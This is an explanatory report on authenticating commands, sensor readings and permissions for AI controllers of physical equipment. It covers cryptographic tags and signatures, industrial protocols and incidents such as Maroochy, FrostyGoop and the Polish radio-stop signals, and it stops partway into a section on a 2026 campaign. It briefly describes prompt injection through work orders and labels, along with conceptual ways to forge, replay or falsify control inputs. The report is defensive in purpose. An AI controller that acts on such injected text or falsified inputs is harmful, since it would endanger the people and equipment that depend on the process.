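# Authenticating commands and sensor inputs for AI systems that control physical operations

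## AI controllers, the inputs they act on, and what makes an input trustworthy

An AI controller is a learned model or a language-model agent whose output changes a physical process, either directly or by setting targets for other equipment. AI controllers adjust the heating in schools and run part of at least one gas plant. They belong to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Like the rest of OT, they act on the inputs they receive: orders from staff, sensor readings, files and, increasingly, ordinary text. Somebody who can forge, repeat or distort these inputs can change what the equipment does without breaking into the controller. The traditional first defence is authentication, which means establishing that a message comes from the sender it names. How much authentication protects a controller depends on what else an input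 needs before the controller should act on it, which a simple control loop can show.

### The control loop

Take a water tank five metres deep with a floor area of 20 square metres. A town draws 18 cubic metres an hour from it, and a pump adds 36 cubic metres an hour whenever it runs. A level sensor under the roof sends a pulse of sound down to the water, times the echo, and turns the result into an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors, converts the current I back into a level h:

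h = 5 m × (I − 4) / 16

A current of 13.6 milliamperes therefore means 3.0 m. The PLC compares the level h with the set point, or target value, which here is also 3.0 m. It starts the pump when h falls below 2.9 m and stops it when h rises above 3.1 m. The pump changes the level, the sensor measures the new level, and the cycle repeats.

The water rises by (36 − 18) / 20 = 0.9 m an hour with the pump on and falls at the same rate with it off. If the pump wrongly keeps running, the water rises from 3.0 m to the rim in a little over two hours.

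A supervisory system (SCADA) is software above the PLC that collects readings from many controllers and sends them commands. Staff see the level on an operator display (HMI) and can enter a new set point there. The display shows the level that the PLC calculated, so if that number is wrong, both the staff's decisions and the pump's operation are based on the wrong level.

### Where an AI controller can sit

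An AI controller could have any of several roles in operating this tank. It could choose the set point, for instance to fill the tank before electricity becomes expensive, or it could run the pump directly. It could also dispatch tanker lorries to whichever tank in the district is running low, or only advise the operator. The controller's role determines what could stop a false input from having a physical effect.

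For language models, Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, favour a slow supervisor above a fast conventional controller. At certain moments t_k the model returns a set of parameters θ:

θ(t_k) = Λ(D(t_k), c(t_k))

Here Λ is the language model, D the data available to it (past measurements, event logs, task descriptions) and c its context, including goals in plain language. Until the next call, the fast controller κ computes its output u from the current state x and those fixed parameters. For a single process with no neighbours this reduces to:

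u(t) = κ(x(t); θ(t_k))

For the tank, θ is the set point, x the level, κ the PLC's rule and u the command to the pump. The fast loop works in milliseconds and the model in seconds or minutes. If a call to the model fails, the old parameters stay in force, so a set point derived from a false input also persists until the next successful call. Du and Chan add a term for hallucination, meaning plausible but wrong output, and assume a limit on how often that term grows large. The term covers mistakes by the model, but not correct reasoning from a forged D.

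Nine national agencies describe a similar arrangement in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), with predictive models near the equipment and language models mostly in business networks. Working installations vary considerably more in how much control they give the AI.

Stockholm's schools are a large example of buildings where an AI sets the targets for heating and ventilation. *AI-Powered HVAC in Educational Buildings* (Paccou and Roussilhe, 2024) studied 87 properties of the municipal school landlord SISAB. According to Schneider Electric, which supplies the building management software, data from the buildings go to a cloud database, the AI combines them with weather forecasts and data from energy providers, and about every 15 minutes it sends new control signals back to the building management system. The AI therefore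 sets the targets directly, while the building management system still operates the valves and fans. Between 2019 and 2023, electricity use in the 87 properties fell by 8.93% and district heating by 3.12%, although a before-and-after comparison is not enough to attribute all of that to the AI. SISAB has connected thousands of temperature and carbon dioxide sensors to its AI system, according to Dig-IT Lab's *SISAB*.

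Learned controllers that position the valves themselves are rarer in buildings. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an older review by Wang and Hong, in which only 11% of the studies had reached a real building. (Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and reward.) *From Data to Valves*, by Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), describes a controller that picks a chilled-water valve position, from 0 to 100%, for each of 104 cooling units every five minutes. It runs in shadow mode, which means the software logs the advice but never executes it. Even in active mode, a fixed rule would limit each change to ten percentage points per cycle. A false temperature reading would affect only the log today, but in active mode it would move a valve. Language models are further from deployment. Ali and colleagues cite a review of 66 studies that places them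 at the research stage for autonomous control of heating and cooling.

The most direct AI control of any deployment described here is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) installed several reinforcement-learning agents there that "directly and autonomously control" acid gas removal, the stage that washes carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide out of natural gas with a chemical called an amine. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions. In the first results, the plant used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and operators intervened manually much less. A detailed evaluation was still under way when Yokogawa announced these results. The drop in manual intervention matters for security because operators who step in less often have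 fewer occasions to notice that a reading looks odd.

The role of AI in controlling robots is less clear in logistics. In mid-2025 Amazon announced that a model called DeepFleet would coordinate the movement of its warehouse robots, then one million machines at more than 300 sites, and cut their travel time by 10%. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says the model coordinates thousands of drive units. The technical paper is narrower in scope. *DeepFleet* (2025), by Amazon Robotics, covers four models trained to predict what robots will do next. The input for each robot is its position, heading, goal and load, and the possible actions are to move forward, turn, load or unload, and wait. A central coordinator issues the tasks, and the researchers "eventually hope" to use what the models learn for more than simulation. Amazon's public statements thus support the claim that DeepFleet influences routes,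 but do not establish that the model alone decides where a robot drives.

Amazon also has a system that only advises managers, who make the decisions. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) describes a planned pilot in Tennessee in which an AI agent reads live data from a warehouse and recommends, for example, where to move staff before a bottleneck forms. False data can still do harm, but a manager may catch it before acting if they have another way of knowing what is happening on the floor.

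### Four kinds of input

Commands order an action, such as "start the pump" or "hold 3.2 m". Sensor readings describe the state of the process. Configuration and program files determine how the controller handles all other inputs. They include the PLC's program, the formula that converts current into level, and the weights of a learned model. Someone who edits the formula so that 20 milliamperes means ten metres instead of five doubles every reading without touching the sensor. Free text includes work orders, labels, maintenance notes and messages from staff. A conventional PLC doesn't use free text, but a language-model agent may get much of its information from it.

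AI controllers blur these categories. The forecasting model in Ali and colleagues' hotel system adjusts its weights after every five-minute cycle, so each temperature reading also slightly changes the program. At MIT, class schedules feed into the heating and cooling set points, and the university plans to connect about 160 classrooms to the registrar's live scheduling tool. A room booking is an office record rather than a sensor reading, but anyone who can change it will be able to change the room's temperature.

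Some machines take free text as commands. In its laboratories, Amazon is testing a version of its Proteus robot that takes orders in conversational language and works out priority, route and timing itself. Amazon plans to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). The current model, used at 25 American sites, moves carts only in dock areas.

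Software design determines how a language-model agent combines text and sensor readings. Xia (2026) describes a typical design in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*. A digital twin, a software representation synchronized with the plant, supplies the sensor readings and system states. The designer writes a prompt template that fixes the agent's behaviour. This template is treated as instruction, while the task and the readings are treated as data. A preprocessing step merges the template, task and readings into one input text. The model then produces an output text, which other software converts into a form machines can execute.

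### Four ways to falsify an input

Spoofing means presenting a false source or a false physical signal as genuine. An attacker on the plant network might send the PLC a set point of 4.9 m while posing as the supervisory system. Someone who can reach the level sensor might hold a board under it, so that the echo returns early and the tank appears nearly full.

Tampering changes a genuine message in transit. For example, an operator orders a level of 3.0 m, but the PLC receives 4.9 m. In a replay, the attacker records a genuine message and resends it unchanged. For example, the attacker could record an order to start the pump when the tank is low and resend it when the tank is full.

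In false data injection, an attacker replaces sensor readings with chosen values to mislead whatever uses them. Suppose the attacker feeds the PLC levels that vary between 2.7 and 2.8 m. These look like ordinary readings, but they never reach 3.1 m, so the pump never stops. The tank overflows while the operator display shows a level slightly below target. An attacker may inject such values by tampering with messages or by replaying old ones, so false data injection overlaps with both tampering and replay.

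### Five properties of a trustworthy input

Each of these attacks deprives an input of a property it needs. There are five such properties, and an input can have any four of them and still lack the fifth. In the examples, operators may choose any set point between 2.0 and 4.0 m, and maintenance technicians may view the settings but not change them.

Origin means that the input comes from the sender it names. Two operators share a shift, and one enters 3.2 m at a display where the other is still logged in. The order is recent, unaltered, and one that either operator could properly have given, but it carries the wrong name. The mistake doesn't affect the water, but anyone who later investigates the change will question the wrong person.

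Integrity means that the input has not changed since it left the sender. For example, if an operator orders 3.2 m and a faulty gateway swaps the digits, the PLC receives 2.3 m. This can happen without an attacker, and the new value is still within the permitted range.

An input is fresh if it is recent and not a recording of an old one. Suppose an operator orders the pump stopped for cleaning on Monday, and an attacker replays the order on Tuesday. The operator did give that exact order and would still be entitled to give it on Tuesday, but the replayed order is not fresh. An old sensor reading is probably false as well as stale, because the level has probably changed since it was taken.

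Permission is a given sender's right to order a given action under given conditions. Suppose a maintenance technician logs in under the correct name and sets the level to 3.2 m. The message is genuine and the level is sensible, but the technician had no right to send the command. A well-meaning employee can send such a command by accident, and so can a poorly configured AI agent with its own account.

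Truth means that the input matches the physical state it describes. The board under the roof makes the sensor measure 4.5 m when the water stands at 2.0 m. The value comes from the right sensor, whose job is to send it, and reaches the PLC at once and intact. The PLC therefore leaves the pump off, and the tank runs dry in a little over two hours. Truth applies to any description of the world, including a statement in a work order that a valve is shut. A bare command describes nothing, so it cannot be false in this sense, though the beliefs of the person who gave it can be.

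### The argument from authentication

Cryptography can attach evidence of origin, integrity and freshness to a message, which lets a controller reject forged, altered and repeated set points. Authentication alone does not show that a message is safe to act on. A rule that lets an AI controller act on every authenticated message is attractive because software can enforce it without any information about the physical process, but the argument that this rule is safe needs four premises that are usually left unstated.

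The first premise is that only honest parties hold the keys. A key is a secret value that a sender uses to mark its messages so the receiver can check them. On the tank, this premise applies to the supervisory system, the sensor if it signs its readings, every engineer's laptop and any supplier with remote access.

Premise 2 is that a genuine sender is entitled to give the order it gives. This premise covers the technician's 3.2 m and any order from an AI agent with its own valid login.

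Premise 3 is that the digitised value matches the physical one. Authentication starts once a number exists, so this premise covers everything before that, from the water's surface through the echo and the electrical current to the formula that calculates h.

The fourth premise is that the controller treats data only as data. For the PLC, this means that a level is just a quantity to compare with the set point. For a language-model agent, it means that a sentence in a work order or on a label informs the model about the job but never acts as an instruction in its own right. Text that acts as an instruction, although the operator did not give it as one, is called prompt injection. In the arrangement Xia describes, the premise has to hold within a single merged text.

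## Proving who sent a message and that it is unaltered and recent

A receiver can check a message's origin, integrity and freshness by calculation, without knowing anything about water levels or temperatures, because these are properties of the message itself. The methods are decades old. Yet most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, according to *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other federal bodies.

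### A tag for one command

Suppose the water tank also has a drain, valve 7, which staff open before cleaning. It releases 60 cubic metres an hour. If the town is drawing 18 and the pump is adding 36, opening the valve lowers the water by (60 + 18 − 36) / 20 = 2.1 m an hour, so a tank at 3.0 m empties in under an hour and a half. To open the valve, the supervisory system sends the PLC a short message m, "open valve 7".

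If a message m carries no authentication, anyone who can reach the network can send it. Many protocols add a checksum, a few extra bits computed from the message with a public formula. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the bits don't match. This catches errors caused by electrical noise, but an attacker can use the same formula to compute a valid checksum for a forged message.

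A message authentication code uses a formula that also needs a secret key K, which the supervisory system and the PLC both hold:

t = MAC(K, m)

The supervisory system sends m together with the tag t. The PLC computes MAC(K, m) for the message it received and opens the valve only if the result equals t. If someone changes 7 to 8 on the way, the correct tag changes too, and nobody can work out the new one without K. A matching tag is therefore evidence of integrity, but it is evidence of origin only in the sense that somebody who holds K made the message. If a dozen pumping stations share K, any of them can pose as the supervisory system.

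An attacker without K can still guess a tag. A tag of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a random guess succeeds once in 2ⁿ attempts on average. At ten attempts a second, guessing a 16-bit tag takes an average of 65,536 / 10 = 6,554 seconds, or about 1.8 hours. A 32-bit tag takes about 13.6 years and a 64-bit tag about 58 billion years. (Trying every tag for one fixed message, without repeats, halves these averages.) Designers choose short tags because each byte takes time on a slow radio or serial link. Even 16 bits can be defensible if the PLC blocks the sender and raises an alarm after 20 wrong tags, since the attacker's chance of success by then is only about 1 in 3,300. However, an attacker could send wrong tags on purpose to get the real sender blocked.

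### Signatures and certificates

Because the PLC also holds K, it could have produced the tag itself, so the tag cannot be used to settle a later dispute about who ordered the valve open. A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The supervisory system signs m with a private key that never leaves it, and the PLC checks the signature with the matching public key, which anyone may know. A thief who takes the PLC apart won't find a key that can sign commands, and an investigator can check the signature on the logged order years later.

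The PLC still needs to know that the public key belongs to the supervisory system. A certificate is a short file, signed by an authority that the site has chosen, that ties a name to a public key until an expiry date. Public key infrastructure (PKI) is the software, staff and procedures that issue, renew and cancel certificates.

Signatures are larger than tags and take longer to compute. A common type is 64 bytes long, but a large quantum computer could break it. CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) addresses this risk. Under ML-DSA, a US standard designed to resist such computers, the smallest signature is 2,420 bytes. Because of the size and computing time, most secure protocols use signatures only at the start of a session, when the two sides check each other's certificates and agree on a new shared key. Tags made with that key then protect the individual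 commands. TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, works this way.

### Freshness

Neither a tag nor a signature stops a replay on its own. An attacker can record Monday's "open valve 7" command with its tag and resend both on Tuesday. The tag will still match the command because neither has changed. Forging a 32-bit tag takes years of guessing, but a replay works on the first attempt, regardless of the tag's length. For the receiver to detect a replay, the tag must cover something that differs in each message.

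A counter is the simplest choice. The supervisory system numbers its messages and computes the tag over both the command and the number c:

t = MAC(K, m, c)

If Monday's order was number 1041, the PLC stores 1041 and afterwards accepts only higher numbers. The attacker cannot renumber the recording without K. The PLC must keep the stored number through a power cut, because a counter that restarts at zero makes every old recording usable again. A counter also does not detect delays. If an attacker blocks message 1041 and delivers it six hours later, 1041 is still higher than the stored number, so the PLC opens the valve unless a later message has arrived in the meantime.

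A nonce, a random number used only once, also protects against delayed commands. When the PLC receives a command m, it replies with a nonce r, and the supervisory system must return MAC(K, m, r) within, say, two seconds. A recording of an earlier response fails because it contains the wrong r. This method needs no clock and no long-term memory, but it adds an exchange of messages to each command.

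The supervisory system can include a timestamp in the data that the authentication tag covers, and the PLC then rejects any message older than a chosen limit. This takes only one message, but the two clocks must be synchronized, and an attacker can still replay a message within the limit unless it also carries a counter. Anyone who can set back the PLC's clock can make an old message look recent, including anyone who can fake the satellite signals that many sites use to set their clocks.

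Sensor readings need the same treatment as commands, because a recorded level with a valid tag replays just as easily.

For a language-model agent, ordinary software has to make all these checks before the model receives the text. Once the task and readings are merged into a single text, as in Xia's design, no tag covers any part of it separately. A statement in the merged text that a message had a valid signature doesn't prove that it did, because an attacker could have written the statement.

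### What common protocols authenticate

Modbus dates from 1979 and is still used in nearly every industry. A Modbus command consists of little more than a device number, a function code such as "write", the address of a register (a numbered memory cell) and a value. It has no field for a tag or proof of the sender's identity. Messages in DNP3, common in electricity and water supply, carry a source address and checksums, but the basic protocol does not verify the address. BACnet links heating, ventilation and other building equipment. Manzella and Hastings (2026) point out in *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* that any device on a BACnet network can read and write values and issue commands. They cite a count of roughly 31,000 BACnet devices in the United States reachable from the internet.

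Newer interfaces for vehicles and robots also leave much of the security to the installer. VDA 5050 is a German industry specification that lets one fleet controller direct automated vehicles from several makers. It sends orders over MQTT, in which a central server, the broker, passes messages to the devices that subscribe to them. Each VDA 5050 message has a running number and a timestamp, but no authentication tag covers them, so an attacker can write new ones. The specification leaves security to the configuration of the broker, which can be set to require passwords or certificates or to accept any client. Even if the broker checks credentials, the vehicle can verify only that the broker passed the message on, because the order contains no proof of which client published it. ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for robot software, has its security features off by default. Unless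 they are turned on, any program on the same network with the same domain number can join and publish messages, including speed commands.

All of these have a more secure version or setting. OPC UA, a newer protocol for exchanging plant data, has had one built in from the start.

| Protocol | Secure version | How it authenticates | What to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus/TCP | Modbus/TCP Security | TLS with certificates at both ends; a certificate can also state a role | Both devices must support it |
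| DNP3 | DNP3 Secure Authentication | A nonce and a tag for critical commands | It does not encrypt |
| BACnet/IP | BACnet/SC | TLS with certificates, usually through a central hub | Receivers rely on the hub for the sender's address |
| EtherNet/IP | CIP Security | TLS or its datagram version, with certificates or shared keys | Older devices on the same network may lack it |
| OPC UA | Built in | Certificates, with a choice of signing alone or signing plus encryption | A third setting, "None", switches both off |
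| VDA 5050 over MQTT | TLS and access rules at the broker | Client certificates or passwords | A compromised broker can forge any order |
| ROS 2 | SROS2 | Certificates and signed permission files | In permissive mode, programs without credentials start unprotected |

In the tank example, DNP3 Secure Authentication would treat "open valve 7" as a critical command. The device at the valve would hold the command, send a nonce, and open the valve only after the supervisory system returned a tag computed over the command and the nonce. The protocol's faster mode puts the tag in the original message, avoiding the extra exchange.

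Equipment that supports a secure version of a protocol may not be using it. CISA notes that sites often disable security features to simplify integration or stay compatible with older devices, and Manzella and Hastings describe BACnet's security extensions as rarely deployed.

### Four cases

In early 2000, the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, began to malfunction. Pumps didn't run when they should have, alarms failed to reach the central computer, and pumping stations lost contact with it. The system's 142 stations exchanged instructions and alarms by analogue radio and identified themselves only by number. In *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, Abrams and Weiss describe how an investigator named Yager told real messages from false ones. The trouble seemed to come from station 14, but Yager visited the station and found it in good order.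 Yager then renumbered it as 3, so that any further message from "14" had to be bogus. This check relied on the new number being secret, but the station sent it over the radio where anyone listening could read it, and the intruder soon began using number 1.

On the evening of 23 April 2000, somebody posing as station 4 disabled the alarms at four stations. At about ten o'clock, police stopped a car and found a station computer programmed to identify itself as station 4. The driver, Vitek Boden, had been site supervisor for the contractor that installed the system, and the council had turned him down for a job. His commands had spilled 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. He received a two-year prison sentence.

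Authentication codes would have stopped an outsider with a radio. They might not have stopped Boden, who had one of the contractor's station computers and its configuration software. If the station computers had held keys, his would probably have held a valid one. The council could have cancelled that key if each computer had its own, but if they all shared a single key, technicians would have had to replace it at all 142 stations.

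Poland's railways have an emergency radio signal, radio-stop, that makes trains within range brake. In August 2023 unauthorized people broadcast it repeatedly. The first wave, on the night of 25 August, delayed more than 20 services in the north-west, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). Two days later police arrested two men in Białystok, one a serving police officer. TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* reported that false signals in four provinces stopped 25 trains on 29 August, delaying them by an average of seven minutes. The security website Niebezpiecznik objected to calling this a "cyberattack" because the signal needs no authentication and nobody had to break into anything.

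According to the news report *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*, the railway operator said safety was unaffected because radio-stop is separate from traffic control. Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW), however, considered that a later case created a risk of a large-scale disaster. Its *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* reports that a 57-year-old man, caught in April 2025, had used the signal for over a year to halt trains on bridges in Wrocław.

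Leaving an emergency signal open is defensible because a false stop usually causes a delay of minutes, whereas people can die if a real warning fails because a key is wrong. The operator's remedy so far is partial. According to the Polish Ministry of Infrastructure, the operator began in 2024 to replace 500 old radio sets with ones that use a modified signal, which is harder to imitate. The operator can switch off the analogue system completely only once a digital radio network is running.

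An attack on heating in Lviv, Ukraine, did more physical harm. *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024), a report from the security firm Dragos, traces the attack using details from the Security Service of Ukraine. Intruders may have entered the heating company's network in April 2023 through a flaw in a router. They collected passwords in November and December, and late on 22 January 2024 they began sending Modbus commands to its heating controllers. More than 600 apartment buildings depended on the facility for heat, and the repair took almost two days in sub-zero weather. Dragos judges that the attackers used FrostyGoop, a program that reads and writes Modbus registers.

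The commands led to wrong measurements because of the way Modbus stores data. A controller's holding registers can contain inputs and configuration as well as outputs, and the same "write" command changes any of them. Someone who can write to the registers can therefore alter the number that the controller uses as a temperature. Suppose the water in a heating circuit is at 40 °C and the set point is 65 °C. If a command changes the stored temperature to 70 °C, the controller leaves the heat off, even though its program and sensor are both working correctly. This matches the account in Dragos (2025), in which the commands modified process values inside the controllers and the heat actuators did not activate because of the false temperature readings. The attackers also installed an older version of the controllers' firmware that lacked the company's monitoring functions, so staff could no longer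 see what was happening.

The two Dragos accounts differ on where the commands came from, which affects whether authentication would have stopped them. Graham and colleagues write that the attackers sent them directly from their own machines, along fixed routes in the network. In the later account, the attackers placed FrostyGoop on a control system workstation. Controllers that required a certificate would have rejected commands from the attackers' machines, but might well have accepted them from the workstation, which would have had its own certificate.

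The fourth case, a weakness in a radio link used on American freight trains, has caused no known damage. A device on the last car reports by radio to a unit in the locomotive and can receive orders to apply the rear brakes, as SecurityWeek explains. CISA disclosed the weakness, CVE-2025-1727, in July 2025. According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025), the devices use a checksum instead of authentication, so an attacker within radio range could send brake commands. These could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. The weakness affects every version of the protocol. CISA had no reports of anyone exploiting it when it last revised the advisory, in September 2025. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, plans no software fix because the fault lies in the protocol, and the Association of American Railroads is pursuing new equipment and protocols instead.

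### Why operators leave the secure versions unused

On 10 February 2026, CISA published *Barriers to Secure OT Communication: Why Johnny Can't Authenticate*. The study draws on interviews with owners and operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy, and food and agriculture about what motivates them to secure their communications and what prevents them from doing so. MeriTalk quotes CISA as saying that secure versions of industrial protocols have been available for more than two decades. WaterISAC's summary, *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026), says that the technology exists and that the obstacles are cost, complexity and operational risk.

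Cost was a primary barrier. Operators told CISA that upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component did originally, and some manufacturers charge a licence fee on top. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* also lists the costs of staff training, certificate management and hardware fast enough for the calculations. Operators thought that dividing the network into separate zones and monitoring the traffic was more predictable and easier to justify. That comparison is fair only if the zones keep attackers out, and attackers have repeatedly reached supposedly separate field networks in the United States, according to GovWin IQ's *Contractor Implications of CISA's OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026).

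Keys also need continuous upkeep. Most of the operators found PKI difficult to install and maintain and needed outside help. Operations staff look after the field devices while the security team looks after the certificates, which may leave no one fully responsible for renewing a pump's certificate. Relying on suppliers is another risk. GovWin IQ mentions one owner in the study who had to remove an entire architecture after the vendor of a proprietary system went out of business.

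Operators also feared outages and a loss of visibility, because engineers diagnose faults by watching the traffic and encryption would hide it from them. Dragos (2021) raised the same concern about energy systems, and warned that badly applied cryptography can reduce reliability and give attackers more to attack. But many operators in the study assumed that secure communication always means encrypting everything. A message can be signed without being encrypted, so engineers with a network monitor could still read a signed "open valve 7" command. CISA advises signing OT traffic broadly and encrypting selectively, especially passwords and key exchanges, which addresses most of the concern about visibility.

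The study is good evidence of why operators hesitate. Because it relies on interviews, it describes the outage risk that operators expect, not how often signing has stopped a plant.

Some specialists doubt that existing plants can realistically use more cryptography. Richard Groome of e2e-assure, a firm that sells security monitoring, told Industrial News (*CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators*, 2026) that old hardware, supplier restrictions and safety certification often rule out a retrofit. Groome recommends that such sites increase monitoring and assurance instead. Monitoring helps, but it is not a substitute for authentication. Manzella and Hastings tested five machine-learning detectors on simulated BACnet traffic, using the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. The best detector scored above 0.99 on attacks that flood or scan the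 network. Scores were around 0.77 on tampering and false data injection, which need only a few messages. A device that checked authentication tags would reject each of those forged messages before acting on it, as long as the attacker had no key.

### Replacing devices or wrapping their traffic

An operator who cannot enable a secure protocol can wrap the old one in TLS, using one gateway beside the supervisory system and another beside the PLC. The first gateway sends a plain command, such as "open valve 7", across the network inside a TLS connection. The second gateway checks the command and passes it to the PLC in its original form, so neither the supervisory system nor the PLC has to change. CISA recommends this as the next best solution where secure protocol support is missing.

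The command is still unprotected between the second gateway and the PLC. Anyone who connects a device to that stretch of cable can forge commands or replay ones recorded there, even though TLS rejects repeated messages inside the tunnel. The second gateway can establish only that a message came through the first, so commands from an infected computer behind the first gateway get the same protection as the operator's. The gateways also become targets, because an attacker who controls one can alter everything that passes through it.

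The risk from the unprotected stretch between a gateway and its device depends on who can reach it. At Maroochy, a gateway at each pumping station would have protected the exposed radio link, leaving only the wiring inside the station unprotected. At Lviv, gateways directly in front of the controllers would have blocked commands from the attackers' own machines, but not from a workstation authorized to use the tunnel. Protecting the end-of-train devices this way would require a gateway at both ends of every train, which is close to replacing the equipment.

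Cloud-based AI control often has the same layout as a wrapped network. In a setup like the one in Stockholm's schools, TLS can protect messages all the way across the internet. But if the building itself uses ordinary BACnet, a laptop in a plant room can still overwrite the AI's set point or falsify the temperatures it receives.

Gateways are therefore a reasonable choice where the exposed link is long and the final stretch runs inside a locked cabinet. Replacement is worth the cost where many people or devices share the local network and one false command could do serious harm. Few sites can replace everything at once. CISA's study suggests starting with remote access, links that cross network boundaries, and uploads of firmware or control logic.

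### Delay and expired certificates

Operators in the study pointed to IEC 61850, a standard for electrical substations that limits certain protection messages to 3 milliseconds end to end. These messages trip circuit breakers during a fault, and an old processor may need longer than that just to compute a signature. The objection is sound for these messages unless the hardware is fast enough, but it is weak for most commands from an AI controller. The chilled-water controller that Ali and colleagues describe works in five-minute cycles, so 3 milliseconds is 0.001 per cent of a cycle.

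Slow links are a wider problem than slow processors. An old serial line at 9,600 bits a second carries about 960 bytes a second, so an 8-byte tag adds 8 milliseconds to a command and a 64-byte signature adds 67. The smallest ML-DSA signature would add two and a half seconds. A designer can avoid much of this delay by signing once per session and using short tags afterwards, with an alarm for repeated failed tag checks. Operators could judge the remaining delay more easily if manufacturers published measurements of bandwidth and performance, as CISA urges.

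Operators worried that if a certificate expired unnoticed, devices would drop critical safety messages, and some considered not enforcing expiry dates at first. CISA's study similarly recommends a phased start, in which devices sign their messages but receivers do not yet discard those that fail the check. Operators can then find faulty certificates before they block any messages. However, during this phase receivers also accept forged commands, such as "open valve 7", and only log the failed check, so the phase needs an end date.

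A receiver can also treat a wrong signature differently from an expired certificate. A wrong signature means that somebody altered the message or lacked the key. If the signature is correct but the certificate has expired, the sender still holds the right key, although the authority no longer vouches for it. The PLC could reject messages with wrong signatures at once but accept those with expired certificates for a fixed period, say 30 days, while an alarm alerts staff to renew the certificate. An attacker who has stolen an expired key could also use it during that period, unless the site has already cancelled it. Signing without encryption makes this rule practical because the PLC can still read a message whose certificate has expired.

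## Permission: which genuine senders may order which actions

A valid certificate identifies the sender of "open valve 7" to the PLC, but whether that sender may open the valve depends on rules that somebody at the site has to write. Even in ordinary work with no attacker, a genuine sender can sometimes give orders it isn't entitled to give. For example, a supplier's contract may end in March while its certificate runs until December. A technician who logs in to read the settings may find that the system also accepts changes. An engineer in a hurry may give a new AI agent the administrator's account.

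### Rules for a single order

A permission rule can depend on the sender s, the action a, the value v, the state of the process x and the time t:

allow(s, a, v, x, t) = yes or no

The simplest systems check only s and a, usually through roles, so the site writes one set of rules for all operators instead of one for each person. On the water tank, operators may change the set point, technicians may view it, and engineers may also edit the PLC's program. An AI controller can have its own role with a narrower range than the operators', such as set points between 2.5 and 3.5 m.

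That range limits the harm. If someone takes over the AI controller and orders the lowest permitted set point, the water level falls to 2.4 m, where the pump starts. The tank then still holds 48 cubic metres, enough to supply the town for two hours and forty minutes. The PLC or a gateway in front of it has to enforce the range. Telling a language model in its prompt to stay between 2.5 and 3.5 m may work most of the time, but a check in the PLC works whatever the model produces.

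A range limit alone can still allow damage. Suppose the water is at 3.0 m and the AI controller alternates between set points of 2.5 and 3.5 m every minute. Each order is within its range, but each one starts or stops the pump, and the resulting 30 starts an hour can overheat a large motor. If the rule also allows only one change every 15 minutes, the pump starts at most twice an hour. The ten-point limit on valve movements in Ali and colleagues' hotel system is a similar rule.

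Opening the drain is rarer and more dangerous than changing a set point, so nobody needs a standing right to do it. The site could instead issue a technician a credential that allows one opening of valve 7 and expires after three hours. A thief couldn't use it after that, whereas a stolen one-year certificate could work for up to 8,760 hours. This requires another system that has to be running whenever work begins, and operators already worry about certificates expiring at the wrong moment. Short-lived credentials therefore suit planned work better than orders that staff may need to give in an emergency.

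The rule can also depend on the state of the process. The PLC might open valve 7 only if the pump is off and a second tank is supplying the town. This blocks a command from an honest technician who has the right credential but is at the wrong tank. But the rule relies on sensor readings, so an attacker who can falsify the second tank's level can satisfy it.

For a few orders, a site may want one person to make the request and another to approve it from a separate account on a separate device, so that an attacker who controls one computer can't do both. The second person adds much less protection if they see only the first person's description of the job, and less still if they approve forty requests a shift. An AI controller could reasonably make requests, but it shouldn't approve its own. Two copies of the same model reading the same data are a poor substitute for two people, since a false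 input that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

### The right to change the rules

All these limits are set in software, and anyone who can load a new program into the PLC can delete them. Permission to reprogram is therefore more useful to an attacker than permission to give any single order.

Many PLCs protect their program with a physical mode switch, often a key on the front of the device. In the "run" position, the PLC executes its program and rejects a new one from the network. In the "program" or "remote" position, it accepts changes. An intruder who has an engineer's laptop, password and certificate still cannot turn the key remotely. The switch does not block changes to set points, because operators have to change those while the plant runs.

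Somebody must drive to the site for every program change, so a contractor who looks after dozens of pumping stations has a reason to leave the keys in "remote". A learned controller, such as the forecasting model in the hotel system, raises another difficulty. The model keeps adjusting its weights, so it has no equivalent of the run position unless its owners give up continuous learning. They could train a separate copy and have an engineer release new weights, say, once a month.

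### The 2026 campaign against US controllers

In 2026 intruders attacked American plants using the right to reprogram their controllers, a right they did not have to steal. Seven US agencies describe the campaign in advisory AA26-097A, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), published on 7 April and last updated on 22 July. The victims included water and wastewater systems, energy companies and local governments. The agencies date the disruption from at least March.

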